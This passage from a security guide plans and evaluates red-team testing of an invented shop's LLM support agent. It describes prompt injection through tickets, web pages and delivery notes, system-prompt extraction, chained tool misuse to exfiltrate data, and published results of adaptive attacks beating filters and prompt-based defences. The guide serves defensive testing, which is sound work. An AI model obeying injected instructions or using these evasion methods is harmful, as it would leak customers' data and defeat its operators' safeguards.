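*We Break Your AI So Real Adversaries Can't*, a sales page for red-team engagements, schedules four days of reconnaissance in which testers try to extract the system prompt, identify the model, list the tools and map the trust boundaries. A client could supply most of this information in an afternoon, so it would mostly be paying testers to rediscover what it already knows. The four days are worth paying for if the client wants to know whether its system prompt leaks, but a client that already assumes it leaks will learn much less.

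It is prudent to assume that attackers know the prompt, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Once one outsider extracts and publishes it, every attacker is partly informed and the black-box success rate no longer applies. If no uninformed ticket had worked at the shop but 18 of 40 informed ones had, most of the protection would have come from secrecy.

Attackers also have more time than testers, who have only a few days. Someone who wants the shop's order records can try for months and learn from each failure. Giving the testers internal documents makes up for some of the difference. A four-day black-box phase shows only what these testers could do from outside in four days, which is probably narrower than what most clients mean when they ask what an outsider could do.

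These objections are good reasons to keep the black-box phase short, but not to drop it. Even a short phase can find a missing login or a leaked prompt, and the same testers can't run a black-box test after they have learned how the system works.

### The argument about black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the general case against relying on black-box access alone. They focus mainly on audits of AI models, and they use "white-box" to mean access to weights, activations and gradients. They classify access to source code, documentation and internal test findings separately, as "outside-the-box" access.

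Several of their arguments apply directly to agents. There are so many possible inputs that black-box auditors must guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. They can't study components separately, such as an input filter apart from the model behind it, which is why the shop's black-box testers couldn't explain their failed tickets. Black-box results are also little help in repairing a flaw. Auditors who know what the developer has already tested can spend their time on something else.

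Google argued the opposite in 2021 while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act, claiming that auditing inputs and outputs, or some other method, would always be a better way to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The shop's lookup function is a clear counterexample, at least for authorisation.

The paper's case for access to model internals is weaker for agents. White-box attacks dominate research on image systems, where an attacker can adjust pixels gradually, and the paper acknowledges that such attacks are harder with text. Hofer and colleagues later gained little from gradients when they attacked agents. The paper also addresses how much access auditors should have but doesn't settle when they should get it. Testers who receive the code on day 12 of 15 have the same access as testers who receive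 it on day 1, if they still have time to read it.

Later work examines which questions need deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that high-stakes questions may need it, and reports that outsiders still have very limited access to model internals and source code. The shop is in an easier position than those auditors because it owns the agent's code and can share it at any time.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), including Casper, extend the argument by separating access to the model, information about it, and time. They propose three levels of access. Even the lowest, which combines black-box access with "minimal" information, includes the system prompt and the model's tools and permissions. Without the prompt, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model failed to answer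 a dangerous question because it lacked the ability or because it was instructed not to.

Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators who have one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, and usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. They are writing about dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, which take longer to examine than a support agent with five tools. Still, a tester who gets the shop's code on the last afternoon has too little time to make real use of white-box access.

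### Two teams, one informed and one not

A client can avoid choosing an order by hiring two teams. At the shop, one team would receive the documents and code on the first day, and the other would receive only customer accounts. Both would attack at the same time, in separate test copies. Inside knowledge wouldn't affect the second team's result, and the first team could read the code without waiting for that result.

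The comparison would also be fairer than the shop's own, in which some of the rise from 7.5% to 45% may have come from practice. It would still have a serious weakness, because with one team of each kind, nobody could separate the effect of the documents from the teams' skill. VeriGrey's comparison with a black-box search had a similar problem, since the informed search also produced more persuasive attacks.

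Small differences would also be hard to detect. If the true success rates were 7.5% for the uninformed team and 15% for the informed one, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 275 independent attempts per team. Most clients would benefit more from spending the money for those attempts on repairs.

A team of two can get much of the benefit. One tester writes the threat model, builds the test copy and keeps the traces. The other receives only the feared outcomes and the public entry points. While the second tester attacks from outside, the first can start reading the code. They share everything when the black-box phase ends. This takes about as many person-days as working in sequence, plus an hour or two of briefing.

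The separation has to include casual conversation, since a remark such as "try it with a customer number" would spoil the result. A tester who works alone can't maintain this separation. The best substitute is for the client to write down the outcomes it fears, and for the tester to spend a day testing the agent from the outside before opening any documents.

### Other ways to divide the work

*Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems*, from the security vendor LevelBlue, recommends nearly the reverse order for many organisations. It starts with an architecture-led penetration test. Testers receive diagrams, tool definitions and, where available, system prompts, then build a light threat model with STRIDE and test each component. After the client has fixed the basic weaknesses, testers run a threat-led exercise, in which they choose a realistic attacker and chain several steps together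 towards that attacker's goal.

The main advantage is that the client can make repairs between the two tests. An architecture-led test of the shop would find the missing ownership check in the first few days. Once the shop had added the check, the threat-led testers would have to look for something harder, instead of spending time on a flaw that anyone with the code could see. The threat-led exercise can also test whether staff notice and respond to an attack, which the four phases here do not cover unless the client asks.

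The shop would lose its chance to learn how easily strangers could have exploited the original flaw. That hardly matters if the agent has not yet launched, but if it has served customers for a year, it affects how urgently the shop should search old logs for real thefts. Similarly, LevelBlue usually puts the architecture-led test first for new systems, but says a threat-led exercise may be more valuable for systems already exposed to customers or connected to sensitive data.

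OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work by what the testers examine: the model, its implementation, the surrounding system, and its behaviour at runtime. Implementation includes guardrails and retrieved data, while runtime includes how people and other agents interact with the system. Testers could examine any of the four with or without inside knowledge, so this scheme can be combined with the phases here. For example, the shop's missing ownership check belongs under the system whether testers find it through an outsider's ticket or a code review.

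OWASP numbers the four phases in its guide but says teams won't necessarily carry them out in that order. Teams spread the phases over the life of a model, from acquiring it to running it. Starting with the model makes sense for a company that trains or chooses one, because attacks that work on the bare model can become test cases for the finished system. The shop would gain less from this because it rents its model and can't repair it. OWASP also advises that gray-box testing, or testing that assumes an attacker has already broken in, may be more valuable than black-box testing for systems deeply integrated into a business.

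OWASP has since published a longer manual with eight phases, announced in its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes the phases. After planning, testers gather intelligence about the target and map its entry points and trust boundaries. They then attack, test whether a compromise can persist or spread, and measure the damage. The last two phases are reporting and repair. This order follows an attacker's progress. Because the detailed mapping comes after reconnaissance, testers can base it partly on what they learned from outside. The manual was still open for public comment in July 2026.

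Other schemes describe general project stages. *Red teaming for gen AI harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, finds that red teaming typically has four steps but follows no single formula. The Japan AI Safety Institute divides its guide into three processes. None of these schemes specifies when a tester should receive the source code.

### Published time budgets

Few figures have been published on how long an engagement takes, and they measure different things. *LLM Red Teaming Framework*, an online guide to testing language models and agents, estimates about 128 hours for 21 steps. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), from the red-teaming software company Dreadnode, reports an automated run of about three hours. Charnock and colleagues give two figures for outside evaluations of advanced models.

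| Source | Target | Team | Time and phases | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Red Teaming Framework* | Language models and agents | Not stated | About 128 hours in seven phases over four weeks; 8 to 16 hours for reconnaissance and planning | Rule of thumb |
| *We Break Your AI So Real Adversaries Can't* | Language-model applications and agents | Two specialists | Two to four weeks; over 28 days, 3 for scoping, 4 for reconnaissance, 13 for exploitation, 4 for reporting and 4 for retesting | Offer |
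| Dheekonda and colleagues | Llama Scout, a model tested without tools | One operator directing an AI agent | About 3 hours for attacks, scoring and classification | Record, by the tool's maker |
| Charnock and colleagues, on the EU's code of practice | General-purpose AI models | Adequate staffing | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Official expectation |
| Charnock and colleagues, on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Models before release | Outside evaluators | About one week | Record |

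Neither of the first two budgets matches the four phases here. The framework divides its active testing mostly by kind of attack, such as prompt injection, data extraction and tool misuse, while the sales page divides its engagement by stage. Neither includes a phase for reading source code, so a client who wants a code review should ask for one.

The totals are closer than they look. At eight hours a day, 128 hours is 16 days of work for one person. Two specialists working full-time for four weeks would put in 40 person-days, but that includes the retest, and the page doesn't specify that both will work full-time. It also has no breakdown for the two-week version, which would have to leave out some of the work.

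The one-week evaluations show that even developers of advanced models may allow far less time than official guidance recommends. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change during a 20-day evaluation, so that the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one released.

None of these figures shows how many more flaws a team finds with each extra day. The budget below is therefore a judgement too.

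### Fifteen days at the shop

The shop buys 15 person-days from a team of two. One tester does the threat modelling and setup, the other does the black-box work, and they share the rest.

| Phase | Usual plan | Small codebase | Severe worst case | Only five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Setup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Black-box | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gray-box | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
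| White-box | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Reporting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 15 | 5 |

The usual plan allows one day for setup, which is enough only if the shop already has a test environment, because realistic substitutes for the email and refund tools can take longer than a day to build. The one day for reporting is also short, at about 7% of the total compared with 14% in the 28-day offer, but it can work if the testers write up each finding on the day they confirm it.

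The black-box tester begins by planting a ticket that should take effect three days later, which must be kept in a separate copy of the system that nobody resets. For the rest of the first day, the tester asks ordinary questions, reads open documentation and checks for missing logins. The tester attacks directly through the chat on the second day and submits the 40 hostile tickets on the third. On the fourth, the tester sets off the delayed ticket, tries attacks through web pages and delivery notes, and repeats any successful attack with a second invented customer.

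In the gray-box phase, the testers spend the first day sorting the 40 tickets by where each one stopped and the next two writing and running 40 informed tickets. On the last day, they try combinations, such as using the page fetcher to open the stock-control panel, and check which of the inside facts an outsider could have learned. In the white-box phase, they read the agent's loop and tools on the first day, follow refunds into the payment library and account settings on the second, and work to confirm each suspected flaw in the test copy on the third.

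If the agent's code is only a few hundred lines and calls little else, one day is enough for the white-box phase, and the shop can save two days for retesting. Short agent code can still require a lot of reading. At the shop, `issue_refund` is two lines long, but finding out whether anything limits refunds also meant reading a library and checking an account with another company.

Now suppose the shop sells medicines, so a single leaked order could reveal a customer's illness. Even after forty failed tickets, the true success rate could still be about 7%, which is far too high here. The plan therefore moves two days from black-box to white-box testing, where the team can check whether the code makes the leak impossible. If the agent is already serving customers, the informed tester should read the lookup function first. A missing ownership check would justify switching the tool off that day.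 A client with this much at risk should also consider buying more than 15 days.

With only five days, the shop should give the documents and code to the informed tester at once and have a working test copy ready beforehand. The other tester spends half a day testing from outside, looking for missing logins and sending perhaps ten tickets. Ten failures would be weak evidence that such attacks don't work, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The code review would still find the missing ownership check, the unenforced refund limit and the unrestricted page fetcher. The shop would mainly lose a usable estimate of what an uninformed stranger can do, and the test of the delayed attack, which takes three days to run.

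### When to move on early

If each phase lasts a fixed number of days, testers can end up staying in one after they have stopped learning anything from it. They should write a rule for when to move on before they start, because a team that has just succeeded will be tempted to declare the phase complete.

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends setting minimum coverage in advance, including which layers to test, how deeply, and with how many test cases. It also recommends that testers report any threat category they didn't test, and it treats gaps in coverage as findings. For the shop's black-box phase, the minimum might be all 40 tickets, both customer accounts, the public web surface, and at least ten different hostile texts in each place an outsider can write.

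A workable rule is to move to the next phase when the minimum is complete and the last half-day has produced nothing that would change the threat model or the plan for that phase. A new tool, a new way in, or a ticket that got further than any before it is a reason to stay, but a fifth success with the same trick is not.

Reaching the feared outcome isn't enough to end the black-box phase. Suppose the agent reveals another customer's orders the first time the tester asks, on the second morning. The tester should report this serious finding to the shop immediately, but hasn't yet tried planted tickets or delivery notes. The tester should complete the minimum at a faster pace and then move on to testing with access to the code, because reading the code will uncover the cause sooner than asking the agent more questions.

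Repeated failure is also a reason to end the phase on schedule. Testers who have found nothing after four days often want a fifth, but the traces can show within an hour whether their tickets reached the model. The days saved should go to the phase with the most unresolved hypotheses, which at the shop would probably be the white-box review.

### The hours that automation saves

Dreadnode's run shows how quickly software can carry out attacks once somebody has chosen the goals. An operator described the goals in ordinary language and wrote no code. An AI agent then selected the attack methods, ran them, scored the replies and sorted the findings. In about three hours it ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials, covering 68 goals. The target was Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. It had no tools, so a successful attack got it to produce harmful or biased text, not to take real actions.

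The reported attack success rate of 85% appears to include refusals. Of the 674 attacks, 401 (59.5%) produced a full jailbreak, 20 produced partial compliance, and the model refused the other 253. The 85% matches the run's 573 findings, of which 152 were low severity. The remaining 421 findings equal the full and partial jailbreaks combined, so the low-severity findings were apparently refusals. Another reason for caution is that the same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the results.

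Dheekonda and colleagues say their system reduces weeks of work to hours, but they didn't time people doing the same job by hand or compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They acknowledge that the run used a limited set of attacks and goals, and say that their comprehensive assessments take days.

Automation saves time on assembling attack software, sending prompts, recording replies and matching findings to lists such as OWASP's, but people still have to check the results. Dheekonda and colleagues note that automated judges can produce false or exaggerated findings, and their software lets an operator correct each verdict. At two minutes each, reviewing all 573 findings would take about 19 hours, more than six times as long as the run.

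The shop would need less review, because a marker string in the outside mailbox proves most of its leaks without a judge. But each attempt would take longer. If restoring the snapshot and running the agent took two minutes, 7,727 attempts would take about 258 hours on one test copy, or 13 hours on 20 copies. A run of 300 tickets would finish overnight on one copy.

Automation might therefore save perhaps two of the eight days that the shop's plan gives to black-box and gray-box testing. It would save little time on threat modelling, and it could lengthen the setup if the team needs more test copies. Somebody would still have to work out why tickets failed and decide whether a strange result matters.

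An automated attacker also needs the same restrictions as the uninformed tester. If someone gives it the shop's tool definitions before a black-box run, the results are gray-box.

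## Reporting, fixing and retesting

After fifteen days, the testers at the invented shop have 21 leaked orders, a set of traces and a few lines of faulty code. The shop's developers need to know what to fix first, and someone has to check that the fixes work.

### What a finding contains

A good finding lets a developer reproduce the harm and a manager judge it without having watched the test. This example finding covers the order lookup.

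| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A mailbox outside the shop received another customer's order records |
| Entry point | The ticket form, which anyone can use |
| What the testers knew | Black-box: public information. Gray-box: system prompt, tool definitions and earlier traces |
| Successes and tries | Black-box 3 of 40, gray-box 18 of 40, with a count for each ticket |
| Traces | All 80 runs, with the versions of the model, prompt and tools |
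| Cause in the code | The lookup takes a customer number from the model and never compares it with the account behind the ticket |
| Permission that made it possible | One database credential that reads every order |
| Not shown | Theft of all orders, which would take hundreds of successful tickets |

The report should state what the testers knew alongside the counts, because 18 in 40 would be far more alarming if the testers had no inside knowledge. The versions matter because a developer who replays a ticket on a newer model may fail to reproduce the problem and close the finding. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes versioned traces among an agent's core components for this reason, and recommends removing personal details from them where necessary.

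The permission suggests a second possible repair, which is to use the narrower credential considered during threat modelling. If nobody has read the code, the report should list the cause as "unknown". A guess such as "the model ignored its instructions" could lead developers to rewrite the prompt when the fault is in a function.

### One flaw from three phases

The same flaw turned up in all three phases. In black-box testing, a stranger's ticket leaked an order; in gray-box testing, a ticket written with some knowledge of the system leaked orders more often; and in white-box testing, a function turned out to have no ownership check. If the report listed these separately, the shop would appear to have three serious flaws, and it might close one finding while leaving the other two open.

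A practical test is whether one repair would stop all of them. An ownership check in the lookup would stop all three, so they become one finding. The missing refund limit is a separate finding because it needs its own check. The mail tool's acceptance of any address, which also allows fraudulent email, is a separate finding too.

The team should merge the findings but keep the success counts for each phase separate. Pooling the counts gives 21 successes in 80 tries, or 26%, which is not the success rate of either an outsider or an insider.

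### Severity when an attack works only sometimes

An exploit for an ordinary software flaw usually works every time, but a hostile ticket may work against an LLM agent once in 40 tries. The team therefore has to rate both the harm and the chance that an attacker will cause it.

If the shop's fraud system blocked a sender after five tickets, an uninformed attacker would have about a 32% chance of causing at least one leak, assuming independent tries. The earlier figure for an informed attacker was 95%. A blocked sender could probably start again under another name, because filing a ticket doesn't require an account. Nobody can undo a leak of personal data, so the finding deserves the highest rating at either probability.

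OWASP has a scoring system for agents called AIVSS, which reached version 0.8 in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and adds an uplift for the agent's abilities:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

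The ten factors include autonomy, tools and memory, and each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 0.97 once a working demonstration exists. The mitigation factor is 1 unless the assessor can show that defences are in place.

Suppose the missing ownership check has a base score of 8.0. The shop's agent might score 1 each for autonomy, tools, control by natural language and unpredictability, and 0.5 each for context, opacity and memory, for a sum of 5.5. The uplift is 2 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 1.07, which brings the final score to 9.1, in the Critical band.

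OWASP says that assessors of agents must think about probability, but its formula has no input for a measured success rate. The shop would score 9.1 whether 1 or 39 of 40 tickets worked. Unpredictability raises the score, so a fully predictable agent that leaked an order every time would score 0 on that factor and 8.9 overall, in the High band.

The mitigation factor falls to 0.67 for strong defences, so no flaw with such a defence can score above 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP reserves that value for defences validated under realistic conditions, so the score is only as reliable as the retest that supports it. The shop can use the bands to sort its findings, but should print the number of successes and tries beside each score. OWASP advises against averaging scores or ranking findings by decimals within a band.

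### Weak findings that form a chain

The missing login on the shop's stock-control panel would get a low severity rating by itself. Combined with the unrestricted page fetcher and mail tool, it could let a stranger submit a ticket that makes the agent read the panel and email out its contents.

The team should rate this exploit chain by its final outcome and measure its success rate by running the whole sequence. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps could mislead, because the wording that gets the agent to open the panel may affect whether it sends the email. The team should also keep a separate entry for each flaw, since different people may have to fix the panel and the agent. The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent also looked harmless until a hijacked agent connected them, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

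Permitted actions can combine into an attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites an example in which an agent lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Each step is routine administration, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent before patching the underlying flaw. That suits the stock-control panel, because limiting the page fetcher to couriers' sites would protect every internal page, while adding a login would protect only one.

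### Three repairs compared

The shop could fix the order leak by writing firmer rules in the system prompt, installing an input filter that scans text for injections before the agent reads it, or adding the ownership check to the lookup code.

| Attack path | Firmer prompt | Input filter | Ownership check in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket asks for another customer's orders | Less likely to work | Stops wording it recognises | Closed |
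| The same request, disguised as ordinary business | Less likely to work | Mostly open | Closed |
| A web page makes the agent email out the current customer's own orders | Less likely to work | Open unless the filter also scans web pages | Open |
| A ticket obtains a refund above $200 | Less likely to work | Stops wording it recognises | Open |
| A ticket makes the agent send fraudulent email | Less likely to work | Stops wording it recognises | Open |

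The prompt and the filter cover more rows, but neither closes any of them. The ownership check closes two rows and does nothing for the rest, so the shop needs further checks in code. The refund limit closes the fourth row. A mail tool that can write only to the person who filed the ticket would close the third and make the fifth much harder. If the ticket-reading tool can open any customer's ticket, it needs an ownership check too.

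*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested similar repairs on a simpler target, a chatbot with three secrets in its system prompt. An automated attacker sent ten attacks per round and used the replies to improve them. An input filter allowed a near-total leak in round 39, and firm rules in the prompt allowed one in round 49. A check in ordinary code blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. It allowed no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, half of them against a version that combined the check with the other defences.

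That last result is less impressive than it looks because the check and the scoring program both searched replies for matching text, so a secret spelled backwards could have got past both. Swept AI, the company behind the study, also sells testing software. The weaker defences also did better together. With the output check removed, the combination leaked fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks and never a whole secret.

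The shop couldn't use the same output check for orders, because customers are entitled to see their own. Its code has to take into account who is asking, and the ownership check does this.

### Why old attacks are a poor test of a repair

Suppose the shop chooses the firmer prompt. Its developers study the 21 successful tickets, write a rule against each trick and send the tickets again. All 21 attacks now fail. This shows only that the new rules stop the tickets they were written against, and an attacker who meets a refusal will try something else.

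Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested how much difference this makes by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, usually using fixed collections of known attacks or automated methods that ignored the defence's design.

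The team used adaptive attacks instead. Its automated methods repeatedly generated attacks, scored the results and used the most promising ones to generate the next batch. One version used gradients, another trained a language model by rewarding successful attacks, and a third had a language model rewrite the best attempts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

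The adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences work through the prompt: one marks trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after untrusted text. They had held the success rate of fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but the adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. The search got past three input filters more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked harmless ones.

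These rates don't predict what would happen to the shop. Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power, chose an attack to suit each defence, and let the search see each filter's confidence score. They tested whether a defence could be broken, but did not measure how much effort a typical attacker would need. However, people with only limited information also succeeded in every case the researchers tested. On a selected set of scenarios, people collectively broke all of them, while the automated search broke 69%.

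### Replies and later results

One response is to combine defences that work in different ways. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that evading several independent signals at once is harder for an attacker than evading a stronger version of one signal. Nasr and colleagues had found that stacking filters did not solve the problem, but most of their filters were similar classifiers trained on similar data. Their result is therefore good evidence against adding more similar filters, but weaker evidence against combining independent defences.

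*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a narrower gap in a smaller comparison. Against a small open model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Some defences that looked best against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

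Kurakin and colleagues tested much newer models in November 2026. Their attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had 320 tries in total to make the target call one irrelevant tool. Most of these calls were harmless, so the target's ability to recognize danger helped it little. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, withstood the first 150 tries in 87 of 100 scenarios and all 320 in 66.

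The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. With those defences on, a similar attacker broke an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. That test used different scenarios and a different attacking model, so the low figure doesn't show how much the outside defences contributed.

### Retesting the shop's repair

How to retest a flaw depends on how it was fixed. For the ownership check, a tester can call the lookup directly from one customer's account and see whose orders it returns. If the check works, the tester should spend the remaining time looking for ways around it, such as another tool that reads orders or a way to log in as somebody else.

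A fix that relies on a prompt or filter needs to be retested with a full adaptive attack. The testers should know what the shop changed, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human red-teamers, and should have at least as many days as before. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) has a useful design for this, in which one attacker uses a fixed attack without knowing the defence, and another revises its attack over up to ten rounds of feedback from each defence. The shop's 21 old tickets could serve as the fixed attack.

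A short retest can be misleading even when the attacks adapt. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, the attacker got almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then suddenly obtained nearly everything. None of the defences had failed completely after 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, but five had within 300 rounds.

### Regression tests

Old attacks remain useful for detecting when a later change undoes a repair. Software developers call this a regression test, and run it automatically whenever the code changes. The shop can write exact tests for its code, as in this invented example:

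```python
def test_lookup_returns_only_own_orders():
    orders = look_up_orders(Run(account_number=1001))
    assert orders and all(o.customer == 1001 for o in orders)

def test_refunds_on_one_order_share_the_limit():
    run = Run(account_number=1001)
    issue_refund(run, "A17", 150)
    with raises(NotAllowed):
        issue_refund(run, "A17", 150)
```

The test database contains orders from several customers. The first test also requires the lookup to return at least one order, because otherwise a broken lookup that returned nothing would pass.

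Tests of the model's behaviour need repeated runs. The shop might replay its 21 successful tickets five times each after every change of model or prompt. The test should count how often the model tries to email the outside mailbox, rather than how many orders leak. Once the ownership check is in place, no ticket can leak an order through the lookup, so the number of leaks would stay at zero even if the model had become easier to fool. A sharp rise in attempts is a warning, but a low count is little evidence that the model would resist new attacks. The same batch should include harmless tickets, to catch a repair that stops the agent from helping customers.

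### Changes that call for more testing

Some changes invalidate only part of an earlier engagement. The table is a judgement about which part to repeat.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Black-box and gray-box attacks with new tickets, plus all regression tests |
| New tool | Threat model, code review of the tool, and attacks that combine it with the others |
| New data source | The list of who can write what, then attacks planted in that source |
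| Wider permission or credential | The worst-case compromise, then a code review of every check in front of it |
| Reworded system prompt | Gray-box attacks on any rule that no code enforces |
| Long-term memory, a second agent, or loss of human approval | The whole engagement |

A single phase is usually enough if the worst case and the possible attackers stay the same. A tool that changes delivery addresses would alter the worst case, because a stranger could then steal parcels as well as records. The shop would need a new threat model and probably a new engagement. The ten factors in OWASP's scoring system are a useful checklist, since a change that raises any of them gives the agent more power or makes it harder to control.

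If the shop's supplier can update the model without notice, the shop should either run the behaviour tests on a schedule or ask for a version that won't change.

An agent can also become less safe without changing, because attacking models improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 tries in 76% of scenarios when Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker, but in only 34% when they used Gemini 4 Argon. Wherever the shop still relies on the model's judgement, such as in the wording of its emails, it should repeat the attacks when much stronger attacking models become available.
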